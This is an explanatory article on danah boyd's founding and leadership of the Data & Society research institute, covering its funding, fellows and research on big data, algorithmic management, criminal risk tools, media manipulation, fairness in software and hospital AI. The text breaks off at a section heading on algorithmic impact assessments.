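# danah boyd and Data & Society: founding, leadership and role in AI ethics

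## How danah boyd founded Data & Society, 2013–2014

Data & Society is an independent nonprofit research institute in New York that studies how data-driven technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI), affect people. The social scientist danah boyd, who writes her name in lowercase, founded it in 2013 with a gift from her employer, Microsoft, and was president of its board until 2022. By then, about forty people worked there, according to Data & Society (2022).

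The work of danah boyd and her colleagues at Data & Society belongs to AI ethics, a loosely defined field that studies how automated systems treat the people subject to them and who should be held responsible when the systems do harm. Because boyd is better known than her forty colleagues, it is easy to credit the wrong person. Credit for the first year and a half is fairly easy to assign because boyd drove the project, though she had help with the events and substantial funding from others.

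### From computer science to the critique of big data

boyd took a degree in computer science at Brown University and a master's at the MIT Media Lab. She then retrained under anthropologists, according to Data & Society's profile *danah boyd*, and earned a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2008 with a study of American teenagers on social network sites. Her method was ethnography: spending long stretches with people, watching and interviewing them, to learn how they themselves make sense of what they do. Microsoft Research, the company's research arm, hired her in 2009. She was a senior researcher there in June 2013, when boyd (2013) updated a CV that also listed posts at New York University and Harvard.

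The institute grew more directly out of a second line of work, on "big data", the early-2010s term for collecting and analyzing very large datasets. Much of that work is now called AI. In boyd and Doyuran's interview *A Sociology of Dragons* (2025), boyd says of her own career that the terms keep changing while the subject stays roughly the same. In September 2011 boyd and Kate Crawford, a media scholar then at the University of New South Wales, gave a keynote at an Oxford Internet Institute conference and posted it as *Six Provocations for Big Data* (2011). They published a journal version, *Critical Questions for Big Data*, in 2012. Crawford later recalled, in Microsoft's *Exploring the Biases of Big Data*, that in mid-2011 very few people were asking critical questions about the use of such data.

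Their first provocation was that automating research changes what counts as knowledge. They compared this to accounting, where the tools partly shape the economic activity they measure. They argued that a researcher who works from whatever a platform records will similarly come to define human behavior as what a platform can record. They also wrote that big data rested on an "interplay of technology, analysis, and mythology", the mythology being the belief that a large enough dataset gives access to a higher grade of truth.

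A third claim boyd and Crawford made is that size does not make a dataset representative. MIT Technology Review's *With Big Data Comes Big Responsibilities* gives their Twitter example, in which about 40 percent of active users signed in to listen and not to post, so the posts may come from a particular kind of person. Most researchers also worked from samples that Twitter supplied, without knowing how it had drawn them. The same article quotes a contrasting view from Peter Norvig of Google, who held that with enough data even the worst algorithm far outperforms what anyone can get from a smaller set. But Norvig was talking about how well a program performs a task, where more data often does help. boyd and Crawford were talking about what a researcher may conclude about people, and collecting more posts provides no information about the users who never post.

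This approach is called *sociotechnical* because it treats a technology and the people, institutions and rules around it as one system. Crawford's example was a set of Twitter data from floods in Queensland, Australia. A technical question about that data would be how accurately a program can pick out the posts that report damage. Even a perfect program would find nothing from places where the flood had cut off power and telecommunications, or from residents who did not use Twitter. A sociotechnical question would be who was able to post, and what happens to everyone else if a relief agency sends its boats where the most posts come from.

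Both papers were lists of good questions and reported no new findings. Answering the questions would take fieldwork, which someone had to host and fund.

### A "think/do tank"

boyd began building a place for that work around the middle of 2013. In boyd's email *Data & Society* (2013), sent on December 11 to a mailing list at Harvard's Berkman Center, she wrote that she had spent six months creating the Data & Society Research Institute, that its launch was still a few months off, and that she was looking for a first class of fellows.

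Both 2013 and 2014 appear as the starting date because boyd founded the organization in 2013 and launched it publicly in 2014. It was legally formed in Delaware in 2013, according to a tax filing in Siviq's *Data & Society Research Institute Inc*, and Microsoft's gift arrived the same year. Later accounts don't agree on a single opening day. The MIT Center for Civic Media (2014) was introducing boyd as the institute's director by February 2014, she appeared on stage with White House officials in March, and Data & Society (2014) announced the first fellows on June 18.

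The call for fellows described the institute as a "think/do tank", meaning that it would both research problems and try to act on them. UNC's *Data and Society Research Institute* (2013) preserves the full text. boyd wanted eight to twelve fellows, and journalists, entrepreneurs, activists and makers could apply as well as academics. Each was to bring a project that would "inform, convene, intervene, or provoke", and the result could be a white paper, an op-ed, an event or a piece of technology. The sample questions included how to widen public access to data while limiting abuse, what complications would come with regulating algorithms, and what could be done about new inequalities arising from predictive analytics. According to the call, much of the program was not yet "hammered out", and the first fellows would help to shape it.

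Microsoft Research, where boyd worked, gave this kind of scholarship generous support. *Big Announcement* (2012), a blog post by a social scientist who joined its New England lab in the same round of hiring as Crawford, describes social scientists working there beside economists and specialists in machine learning. But a company lab is an odd place to draft rules that would bind companies, and it has no particular reason to host an activist or a city official for a year. Universities offered independence, but they mostly reward publication within a discipline, whereas the call asked for projects that "don't easily fit into a box".

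boyd's later account puts the weight somewhere else. Speaking to Doyuran in November 2024, she said she had wanted an "alt-ac" space (the term is short for "alternative academic", a research career outside the university) for kinds of research that rarely appear outside academia, above all in-depth qualitative research. That is consistent with her training and with what the institute went on to fund. It is not what she advertised in 2013, though. The call for fellows does not mention qualitative or ethnographic work at all, and most of its sample questions concern policy advice, oversight and new mechanisms for sharing data. The call was only one part of the plan, since boyd also meant to hire researchers for separately funded projects. Still, the early institute looks more like a convener and policy workshop than the retrospective version does, and the scholarly purpose probably became clearer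 to her as it went along.

She added that there had "never been a funding model" for such research. Qualitative work is slow, and its results are hard to promise to donors. In her experience, corporate money had been much more flexible about this than typical philanthropy.

### The first money, and boyd's own position

Data & Society began with corporate money. Its *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* acknowledges a "generous gift" from Microsoft in 2013 but gives no figure. Its *Funder List*, which covers donations above $10,000, names only Microsoft Research and Microsoft Corporation for 2013, and lists Microsoft Corporation's support as running to 2015.

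*Data & Society Research Institute*, ProPublica's collection of the institute's tax filings, lists $1,367,500 in contributions from all donors for the first fiscal year, which ended in May 2014. Microsoft cannot have given more than that in the first year, and it probably gave somewhat less, because several foundations were already sponsoring the institute by March 2014. The institute had hardly any staff and spent $210,571 that year, only $36,413 of it on wages. It carried almost $1.16 million forward, so boyd could rent space and recruit without waiting for a foundation to decide whether to fund the institute.

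Foundations soon began funding the institute. The two largest early grants of known size came from the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, which had also supported boyd's doctoral research. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute*, one was $400,000 over two years and four months to study "intelligent systems", software that exercises judgment in place of human managers in fields such as medicine, finance, transportation and security. It paid for a project called Intelligence and Autonomy, so the institute was already studying AI, under a similar name, while most of its other projects were still about "data". The other grant was $875,000 over three and a half years for work on privacy and trust in "connected learning", MacArthur's approach to educating young people across schools, libraries, museums and the internet. In January 2015 Inside Philanthropy's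 *A New Think Tank on Data and Society* reported that both grants came from a program for emerging and unproven issues that typically made about five awards a year.

In 2013, Data & Society's only funder was Microsoft, boyd's employer. For 2014 the institute listed thirteen funders, including the Ford, Gates, Knight, Sloan, Open Society and Robert Wood Johnson foundations, the National Science Foundation, Microsoft, and a startup program run by Samsung. Contributions reached $3.4 million in the second fiscal year. Microsoft continued to give until 2017, and the argument over corporate money came later.

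boyd took no pay from any of this. The filing for the second year names her as president, with the entrepreneur Anil Dash as treasurer and the legal scholar John Palfrey as secretary, all three at $0. The filing for the year to May 2016 puts her at one hour a week, the same as the other two. That figure can't be a serious measure of the work: boyd was recruiting the fellows and organizing the conferences, and she told Doyuran that the constant fundraising burned her out. It looks like a standard entry for an unpaid board member. Informally she went by "Chief Instigator".

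She kept her job at Microsoft Research throughout. If she did some of her work for the institute during her Microsoft hours, the company was also donating her time, and nobody put a value on that contribution.

### Two meetings in 2014

On January 17, 2014, in a speech about American intelligence programs, President Barack Obama appointed his counselor John Podesta to lead a 90-day review of big data and privacy. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy then arranged three conferences with academic partners, including one with MIT on the technical side of privacy and one with Berkeley on law and policy. The office held the second of the three in New York on March 17 with New York University's Information Law Institute and the newly opened Data & Society.

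boyd organized it, with help from Crawford, Helen Nissenbaum of New York University and Geoffrey Bowker of the University of California, Irvine. The Sloan Foundation's *Data & Society Research Institute* records a grant in boyd's name for the workshop. It filled a day and ended with a public session, at which Nicole Wong, the White House's deputy chief technology officer, gave the keynote. The panel, as NYU Law's *“Big Data” discussion features experts from NYU and the White House* (2014) lists it, included Crawford and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who later joined the institute's board.

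Data & Society's *The Social, Cultural & Ethical Dimensions of “Big Data”* (2014) sets out the workshop's six themes, several of which remained major concerns in AI ethics for the next decade. One was algorithmic accountability, which means making those who build or use an automated system answer for its effects. The organizers asked whether markets and regulators were enough, and what journalists could add. Under "predicting human behavior", they raised the issue of due process when employers, hospitals or the police act on a model's forecast. Another theme was the gap in power between people who supply data and organizations that collect it.

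The meeting produced videos, primers and detailed workshop notes, but how much it affected policy is hard to say. When the White House published its report on May 1, Data & Society wrote in *White House Big Data Report* (2014) that the March event was one of the gatherings that had "helped to inform the review", and it welcomed the report's attention to discrimination and unequal power. Some influence is plausible because the White House co-hosted the event, but no particular passage of the report traces back to the New York meeting. Podesta's team also heard from companies, agencies, advocates and the public, and civil rights groups had raised concerns about discrimination independently. *Civil Rights and Big Data* (2014) reproduces principles from that winter, signed by the NAACP and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights among others, that called for fairness in automated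 decisions and an end to high-tech profiling.

A more definite result was a council on research ethics. The organizers had said in March that the discussions would feed into the planned council, and the National Science Foundation (2014) gave it $299,840 in funding starting in April. The council was to work out how scientists should handle the ethical and social effects of big data projects from the start. After two years of meetings, it published a white paper, Metcalf, Keller and boyd's *Perspectives on Big Data, Ethics, and Society*.

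The March discussions also led to the year's second large event, a conference on data and civil rights. The institute held it on October 30 at the Newseum in Washington, with the Leadership Conference and New America's Open Technology Institute. Data & Society's *Data & Fairness* credits the civil rights groups' principles as a foundation for the work. The guests came from civil rights organizations, government, industry, philanthropy and research, and many did not share a vocabulary. So the hosts prepared short briefing papers, one on the technology and six on areas where civil rights law already had a history: criminal justice, education, employment, finance, health and housing.

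boyd was a co-author of at least two of the briefings, and in each the existing injustice or policy problem gets as much attention as the software. The criminal justice one, by Rosenblat, Wikelius and colleagues (2014), in *Data & Civil Rights*, starts with the fact that people of color made up 30 percent of the American population and 60 percent of those in prison or jail. A program that learns from the records of such a system learns from that disparity too. In the *Data & Civil Rights Education Primer* (2014) by Zeide, Rosenblat and colleagues, the difficulty is plain ignorance. Reformers expected student data and predictive tools to widen opportunity, but hardly anyone had assessed the programs, so it was hard to tell who benefited.

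The hosts put the briefings and write-ups of the discussions online. In *Data and Civil Rights* (2014), one early reader hoped to use much of the material in the next year's plans for the Digital Civil Society Lab at Stanford University. In November, the Ford Foundation, which had backed the conference, approved another $100,000. The foundation's *Data & Society* (2014) gives the purpose as bringing civil rights leaders, technologists and researchers together on the same six areas.

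## Research and fellowships while boyd led the institute, 2014–2017

Data & Society's first twelve fellows started in the summer of 2014, a few months before the civil rights conference. boyd had asked for a mix of people, and the group included a librarian who worked on readers' privacy, an editor at the news site Quartz who wanted to explain data issues through fiction, and Tim Hwang, a partner in a law firm and technology consultancy, who was to lead the work on intelligent systems.

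The second class also had twelve members, three of them returning, according to Data & Society (2015). Natasha Singer, a *New York Times* reporter, planned to catalog the data that schools and education companies collect about children. The third class had seven fellows and four residents, including two artists, according to Data & Society (2016). Data & Society (2017) named eight people to the fourth class and expected a ninth.

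The terms became more fixed as the program grew. For the second class, Data & Society (2014) offered about $30,000, which fellows could take as a stipend or as project support. Part-time fellows had to commit at least their Thursdays to the institute. By the fourth class, Data & Society was paying $25,000 for two days a week over ten months, or $12,500 for one day, plus up to $5,000 in project costs. Few people could live in New York on that, so most fellows presumably had another income.

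The institute asked fellows to join a monthly reading group and encouraged them to run workshops and publish with the staff. It did not want fellows who planned to spend the year alone with their own research. The fourth class was to form a group of about 35 with the in-house researchers and postdocs. A year later, *Data & Society Call for 2018-2019 Fellows* (boyd, 2017) gave the figure as about 45.

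Each of the first four classes of fellows included a current or recent Microsoft employee. One of them, the company's director of consumer affairs, came to develop a framework for dealing with data-driven discrimination. These fellows gave the others contacts in the industry, but people from Microsoft, the institute's founding donor, were also helping to shape the research questions.

boyd's own name is on a fairly small part of the research. Early in 2015 she wrote a report on police body cameras with Alexandra Mateescu and Alex Rosenblat, which warned that the cameras were no panacea, according to coverage in Data & Society's *Press & Announcements*. She also co-wrote briefings on policing and the courts, a white paper on research ethics, and an editorial, Barocas, Boyd and colleagues (2017), in *Social and Technical Trade-Offs in Data Science*. The studies of automation accidents and of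 Uber drivers belong to other people, who thank boyd in their acknowledgments.

### Moral crumple zones

The MacArthur Foundation's grant funded Hwang's project, Intelligence and Autonomy. In 2015 he and the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish wrote a history of lawsuits over aircraft autopilots, and Elish developed a more general idea from it in *Moral Crumple Zones*. She posted the first version in April 2016 (Elish, 2016) and set out the full argument in the journal article (Elish, 2019).

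A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system they barely controlled fails. Elish's term compares the operator, who protects the technology's reputation, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives Air France Flight 447 as the clearest case.

The plane, an Airbus A330, was flying from Brazil to France in 2009 when ice blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot can't work without that reading, so the plane switched to a mode in which the pilots had control and the computer no longer prevented a stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and stops holding the plane up. Pilots recover by pointing the nose down. One of the junior pilots, probably in a panic, pulled the nose up.

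The wings should have met the air at about 3 degrees, and a stall begins at 10. The angle reached 23 degrees and then 41, at which point the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, as if he had made a mistake. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and for a time one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, and all 228 people aboard died.

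French investigators described a combination of causes, including the plane's feedback to the crew, the crew's training and their responses. American headlines focused mostly on the pilots. Elish quotes a CNN story that reported that the crew lost "cognitive control" and mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew the tubes could ice up. The company had begun replacing them but hadn't yet done so on this plane.

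Elish argues that the rules also shift blame toward the pilot. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Under the certification standards, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. So an autopilot can hand control to a confused crew in an emergency and still count as having worked, which leaves only the crew to blame. But automation makes taking over harder, because pilots pay less attention when they have little to do and lose skills they don't use. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses.

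The pilots made the fatal error, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to avoid it. But she argues that they were blamed more than their control over the situation justified. That seems right for this crash, but she offers no way to measure blame or control, and her evidence about blame comes from selected news stories rather than a count of the coverage. She also writes about public perception, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside.

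Elish also describes a case in which the press blamed the computer instead of the operators. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that operators are most likely to be blamed right after a highly publicized accident, before anyone has worked out what happened.

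### Uber's drivers

Uber called its drivers independent entrepreneurs, but its software made many of the decisions an entrepreneur would expect to make. This is *algorithmic management*, a term other researchers coined in 2015 for the use of software to assign, price, monitor or evaluate people's work.

For *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, Rosenblat and Stark (2016) followed five online forums for drivers from December 2014 to September 2015. They gathered about 1,350 items, including posts and emails from Uber's support staff, and interviewed seven drivers at length. Rosenblat worked at Data & Society and Luke Stark at New York University, and a Microsoft Research group paid for part of the study.

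Uber drivers had about 15 seconds to accept a ride request, without seeing the destination or the fare. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare was $5. Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20 percent of the remaining $4, so the driver got at most $3.20, before gas, for a trip that might have started with a 15-minute drive to the passenger. Drivers could turn down a request, but Uber expected them to accept 80 or 90 percent and could suspend them for canceling unprofitable trips. Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge that hiding the destination may have made it harder for drivers to refuse people going to neighborhoods they disliked.

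Surge pricing temporarily raised fares where ride requests exceeded the available drivers. Drivers saw these areas in color on a map and headed for them, but the price depended on where the passenger was. A driver who had gone to a zone paying 3.5 times the normal rate could get a request from the next zone at 1.5 times. The surge also disappeared if enough drivers came. Uber sent messages about predicted demand in much the same language it used for measured demand. When one driver complained about a dead evening that Uber had billed as the biggest night of the year, support staff replied that such predictions were "never going to be 100% accurate".

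Uber left much of the supervision to passengers, who rated each driver from one to five stars. The app averaged a driver's last 500 rated trips, and drivers needed an average of about 4.6 to stay on it. A passenger who gave four stars for a decent ride was therefore rating the driver below the cutoff, often without knowing it. Uber emailed drivers advice on what earned high ratings and told a court that these were only suggestions, but drivers who ignored them risked losing their work.

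The study is good evidence of how the app worked, because a rule like the hidden destination applied to every driver, but not of how many drivers felt controlled or what they earned on average. Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge that people who post on forums may have stronger opinions or more problems than other drivers. In a survey that Uber commissioned, 85 percent of drivers said flexibility was a major reason for doing the job. That doesn't contradict the study, since a driver can choose her hours and still have little say over what happens during them.

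Whether this made the drivers employees was then being contested in a California class action. *Regional Diversity in Autonomy and Work* (Rosenblat and Hwang, October 2016) added a MacArthur-funded case study of Uber and Lyft drivers. The institute continued its labor research after that.

### Criminal courts and research ethics

boyd had a more direct part in the work on criminal justice. For a second Data & Civil Rights event in October 2015, she co-wrote briefings on the courts and the police. The first, by Christin, Rosenblat and boyd (2015), covers statistical tools that American courts used in four areas: bail, sentencing, probation and parole, and juvenile justice.

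Such a tool takes a few facts about a defendant and estimates the risk that the person will commit another crime, or miss a court date if released on bail. Some facts, such as earlier offenses, come from the criminal record. Others may include age, sex or employment. Two people with the same charge and record can therefore get different scores because one has a job. Relying on the record alone wouldn't remove the racial disparities that Rosenblat and colleagues had described the year before, because people whom the police stop more often tend to have longer records.

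The companion briefing, by Brayne, Rosenblat and boyd (2015), is about software that forecasts where and when crimes are likely to happen and who may be involved. Both briefings were primers for workshop participants and did not test whether a particular tool was accurate or biased.

Judges frequently override what the software recommends, so a test of accuracy alone would not show how a tool affects defendants. Someone also has to watch how people in a courthouse use it. Angèle Christin, a sociologist who had already done an ethnography of sentencing in a French court, came to the institute as a fellow in 2015 to compare how algorithms change the daily work of judges and journalists. Another fellow, the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, looked for ways to keep learning algorithms from reproducing prejudiced decisions. Rebecca Wexler, a fellow who had just finished law school, planned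 to work with the Legal Aid Society on motions to make the owners of forensic software disclose their source code.

boyd was also a co-author of the white paper from the Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society, which Metcalf and colleagues released in May 2016. The Council for Big Data, Ethics, and Society had members from law, computer science and geography, among other fields. Its main finding was that the existing rules of research ethics did not fit research that combines large datasets.

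The Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, exempted public datasets from ethical review on the assumption that data already in public could do little further harm. But Metcalf and colleagues point out that two harmless datasets can reveal something sensitive about a person when a researcher combines them. The council therefore told the Department of Health and Human Services that what researchers do with data matters much more than whether the data are public. The final revision of the rule, in January 2017, still kept an exemption for public data.

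The white paper also covers a Facebook experiment, published in 2014, that changed the feeds of 689,003 people to see whether the emotional tone of posts would spread. The users had agreed only to the company's terms of service. The council raised more questions about such cases than it answered, including whether routine product testing counts as research at all. Its broadest recommendation was to create more places to discuss these questions, which is sensible but would require very little of companies.

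### Media manipulation and its critics

Alice Marwick, a media scholar in the third class of fellows, led the institute's project on media manipulation, and Rebecca Lewis was its research analyst, according to Lewis and Marwick in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. Their *Media Manipulation and Disinformation Online* (2017) grouped manipulators into trolls, Gamergaters (participants in a 2014 harassment campaign against women in video games), hate groups and ideologues, conspiracy theorists, and influencers.

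Marwick and Lewis used "attention hacking" to describe how far-right groups got ideas into the news. A group would push a meme or a story on social media, sometimes with automated accounts, and target journalists, bloggers and influencers who might repeat it. This worked partly because newsrooms depended on social media and audience metrics, and favored novelty. The findings don't show how many people these tactics persuaded.

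The project grew into the Media Manipulation Initiative, with Joan Donovan as research lead. The Hewlett Foundation awarded $600,000 for the initiative over three years from July 2018 (*For Support Of Their Media Manipulation Initiative*). boyd and Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft wrote a related primer on "data voids," search terms that return so little good material that a manipulator can easily fill the results.

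Conservatives objected to this work. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles nonprofits from a conservative standpoint, wrote that Data & Society "promotes censorship of online speech" and looked almost exclusively at misinformation from the far right. Its main evidence for the censorship charge is a January 2017 essay by Marwick. She worried that defending free speech above all other values could help white nationalists, and suggested that the United States might benefit from the approaches of Canada and Britain, which restrict some hate speech by law. The essay gives the charge some basis. The charge fits the 2017 report less well, because much of the weakness Marwick and Lewis found was in newsrooms, and it isn't censorship for an editor to decline to amplify a hoax.

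The complaint about selection is stronger. A study of far-right groups can show how they operate, but not whether other groups use the same methods. Data & Society's *Annual Report 2017–2018* defines the initiative's subject more broadly, as the incentives to game information systems, whoever does it. In the report, Data & Society also promises to protect researchers from outside interference, but that promise concerns funders, not political slant.

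Lewis's next report, *Alternative Influence* (2018), traced who appeared as a guest in whose YouTube videos. It mapped about 65 political influencers across 81 channels, from mainstream conservatives and libertarians to open white nationalists. Lewis argued that even a debate can introduce an extremist to the other person's audience and make the extremist look like a normal participant. Her case therefore doesn't assume that people who appear together agree, which would be guilt by association. The map shows that viewers could move through these guest appearances from mainstream influencers to extremists. Researchers would need to follow individual viewers over time to learn how many did so and whether it changed their views.

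## boyd's handover and the turn to AI accountability, 2017–2023

By the time Lewis published her YouTube report, boyd had stopped running the institute. In September 2017, Data & Society named Janet Haven executive director. Haven had spent over a decade at the Open Society Foundations, one of the institute's early funders, and was already Data & Society's director of programs and strategy. boyd remained president and kept responsibility for governance, outreach and new research opportunities.

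The announcement doesn't mention a previous executive director. boyd seems to have led the institute herself until then, with the help of a team. Haven probably did much of the daily management before she had the title, since Anil Dash, speaking for the board, praised her "astute stewardship of recent growth". The research group, including fellows, was approaching 45 people at the time.

boyd also had another project. In 2016 she began to study what makes data legitimate, and she told Doyuran that she spent four years embedded in the US Census Bureau for it.

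From 2017, Haven ran the institute, and boyd shared responsibility for its strategy, finances and integrity with the other directors. The second step of the handover came on October 4, 2022, when Data & Society announced that the board had unanimously chosen Charlton McIlwain as its president. McIlwain, a vice provost at New York University and the author of *Black Software*, a book about the internet and racial justice, had joined the board in February 2021. boyd chose not to renew her seat, which ended on March 1, 2023, and became an adviser.

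### The argument over corporate money

Microsoft made its last grant to Data & Society in 2017, the year Haven took over. In *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, argued that technology companies were funding academic work on ethics to prevent legal restrictions. Ochigame cited Data & Society as an example because a Microsoft researcher directed it and a Microsoft grant had helped to start it. This was partly out of date, since Haven was now in charge and the grants had stopped, but boyd was still president of the board. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared the industry's funding of AI research with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. They counted professors with industry funding at four universities, so their figures don't cover independent institutes like Data & Society.

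Neither Ochigame nor the Abdallas identify a case in which Microsoft changed a Data & Society finding. But a donor can influence research in other ways, such as by making some questions easier to fund than others. Microsoft may also have had influence through its employees among the early fellows.

The institute adopted a gift acceptance policy in January 2020, a few weeks after Ochigame's article. Such policies usually take longer than that to write, so the article probably didn't prompt it. Under it, Data & Society refuses anonymous gifts and considers a donor's ethics, other grantees, commitment to diversity and any conditions on the money. It also turns down donors whose perceived influence might cast doubt on the institute's independence. The policy doesn't rule out corporate gifts. Data & Society's *Our Supporters* repeats the institute's promise to keep funders from interfering in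 its research.

boyd thinks the institute lost something when it stopped taking corporate money. She told Doyuran that Data & Society could no longer fund research as deep as it had in the early years, "when it was still kosher to take corporate funding", which she had found more flexible than foundation grants.

boyd raised money from both companies and foundations, so she is well placed to compare them, though she also worked for Microsoft throughout. Even flexible funding can bring a company influence or a better reputation. Foundations have also taken chances on research. MacArthur paid for the project that produced the concept of the moral crumple zone, and the institute's long study of a hospital in North Carolina came out three years after Microsoft's last grant.

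boyd faced a separate dispute in 2022 over Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit that counsels people by text message, where she had been a director from the start. In January, Politico's *Suicide Hotline Shares Data with For-Profit Spinoff* revealed that the nonprofit had given anonymized data from these conversations to Loris.ai, a company it had launched to sell customer service software. Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement within days. In a blog post, *Crisis Text Line, from My Perspective* (2022), boyd described the decisions the board had faced and wrote that it now believed it had been wrong to share the data.

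The nonprofit had relied on texters' agreement to its terms of service. The white paper boyd co-wrote in 2016 had raised the problem with this in discussing Facebook's experiment on its users, and a person in crisis is even less likely to read the terms.

### Five traps in making software fair

The best-known research that boyd co-wrote in these years is about computer scientists' attempts to build fairness into software. Programmers rely on abstraction, treating a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring whatever surrounds it. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that fairness is a property of a whole court or hiring process, so a programmer who looks only inside the box can't guarantee it. Lead author Andrew Selbst worked at the institute, and co-author Sorelle Friedler had been a fellow there. The other co-authors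 were computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Janet Vertesi of Princeton University.

They describe five traps:

- The *framing trap* is leaving out part of the system that determines whether the result is fair, such as the judge who reads a risk score.
- The *portability trap* is reusing a tool in a setting that differs from the one its designers had in mind. Even two courts may differ too much to share one.
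- The *formalism trap* is treating a mathematical formula as the full meaning of fairness, which people also argue about in courts and in politics.
- The *ripple effect trap* is overlooking how a tool changes the people and institutions around it. A judge who sees a score for future danger at every sentencing may come to give less weight to rehabilitation, which has no score.
- The *solutionism trap* is assuming that the best solution must involve technology.

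Bail decisions illustrate the framing trap. Suppose the makers of a risk assessment tool guarantee that it recommends release equally often for Black and white defendants, and it recommends releasing 80 out of 100 in each group. The judge makes the final decision and can override the tool. If she detains everyone the tool rated too risky, plus 10 of the 80 Black defendants and 2 of the 80 white defendants it recommended releasing, then 70 Black defendants and 78 white defendants go home. The tool meets its makers' guarantee, but the court still releases the two groups at different rates, and the makers would have to count the judge's decisions to find out.

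A better fairness formula wouldn't solve this, and it's often unclear which formula is better. Journalists at ProPublica judged a risk score called COMPAS unfair because its error rates differed between racial groups. Northpointe, the company that made it, replied that the score was equally accurate for each group. Selbst and colleagues argue that mathematics can't settle such a conflict, because the right choice depends on the setting. When software wrongly rejects a résumé, the applicant loses a chance at the job, whereas a wrongly accepted résumé makes a little extra work for the employer. In a bail hearing, a wrong prediction of risk can keep someone in jail.

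American regulators treat it as a warning sign if an employer selects one group at less than 80 percent of the rate of another. Computer scientists have turned this rule into a measure of bias, but it covers only the first step of a lawsuit. The employer can then argue that its test is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the person suing can try to show that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminates less.

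Selbst and colleagues draw on earlier studies of technology and ran no experiment, so they don't show how often designers fall into each trap or how much harm results. Their main advice is that designers include at least one social element, such as an institution or a possible human action, in the system they analyze. They admit that nobody can include everything, so designers have to decide how much is enough. They also acknowledge that judges without software are prone to bias. The traps are good reasons to test a tool in a working courtroom before relying on it, but they don't show that a judge would be fairer without one.

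*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applies the list outside fairness research, to AI safety and related fields, and concludes that all of these fields are prone to the formalism trap.

### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

Elish, who came up with the concept of the moral crumple zone, spent about two years studying how a Duke University hospital put an AI system called Sepsis Watch to use. The hospital switched it on in its emergency department in November 2018, and Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins published the study's results in 2020. Sepsis occurs when an infection sets off inflammation throughout the body, and it can shut down the organs. Doctors can treat it if they catch it early, but its symptoms look like those of other conditions.

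Duke already had pop-up alerts for sepsis, but its overworked staff had learned to dismiss them. The new system used a deep learning model trained on about 50,000 patient records. It scored emergency patients every hour and flagged those at medium or high risk on an iPad. Rapid response nurses in another part of the hospital watched the iPad and phoned the emergency doctor about high-risk patients. The doctor decided whether to begin treatment.

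For an early paper (Elish 2018), Elish spent about 20 hours interviewing technologists, clinicians and administrators, and about 15 hours observing in the emergency department and a cardiac intensive care unit.

The phone calls reversed the usual chain of command, because nurses were now telling doctors which patients to look at. In *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*, Hao reports that one nurse recalled thinking "Are you kidding me?" The nurses often had no earlier relationship with the doctors they called and had not seen the patients. They also couldn't explain an alert, since the system gave a score without a reason.

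The nurses worked out how to make the calls succeed. Before phoning, they read the patient's chart so that they could defend the warning with medical evidence. In Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, they recount learning when the doctors were busy and asking how a doctor was doing to gauge his mood. The head nurses held pizza parties to win over their colleagues. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call all this "repair work" because the new system had broken working relationships that somebody had to mend. They argue that hospitals and technologists undervalue this work because the credit for innovation usually goes to those who design a system.

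Some of the repairs may have had drawbacks. The nurses were supposed to call at once about a high-risk patient, but Hao reports that they decided to make one call a day about several patients, when the doctors were least busy. Doctors may have listened better, but a patient whose alert came just after the call could have waited hours.

Hospital managers told Elish and Watkins that Sepsis Watch had dramatically improved care. It's unclear how much of that came from the software. According to Royer's (2020) summary of the study, *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins wondered whether the nurses' calls had helped simply by keeping sepsis on doctors' minds. Interviews can't separate the effect of the software from that of the calls. Duke would have needed to compare nurses' calls made using Sepsis Watch with similar calls made without it.

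The study is stronger on what the nurses did. Some staff had invented wrong explanations for the alerts. One nurse believed that the system searched records for keywords, and a doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were. Mark Sendak, one of the project's leaders, told WIRED that his team changed its training and documentation after feedback from the nurses (*AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*). The developers had invited Elish to study the project, and she co-wrote their paper on it, *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019). She therefore had unusual access but was not a fully independent observer.

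### Customers as supervisors

The institute also continued its research on algorithmic management after the Uber studies. In *At the Digital Doorstep* (2022), Aiha Nguyen and Eve Zelickson studied how customers use doorbell cameras to manage delivery workers. A delivery company's software already assigns packages and tracks drivers along their routes. With a doorbell camera, customers can also supervise drivers at the door by watching them, giving them instructions and sending the company a recording with a complaint.

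Uber had likewise left much of its supervision to passengers, through star ratings. But an Uber passenger is in the car for the whole trip, while a customer with a camera may see only a few seconds of a delivery, such as a driver throwing a package, and not the schedule that made him hurry. The customer also buys the camera, so the company pays nothing for this supervision.

### What an algorithmic impact assessment needs

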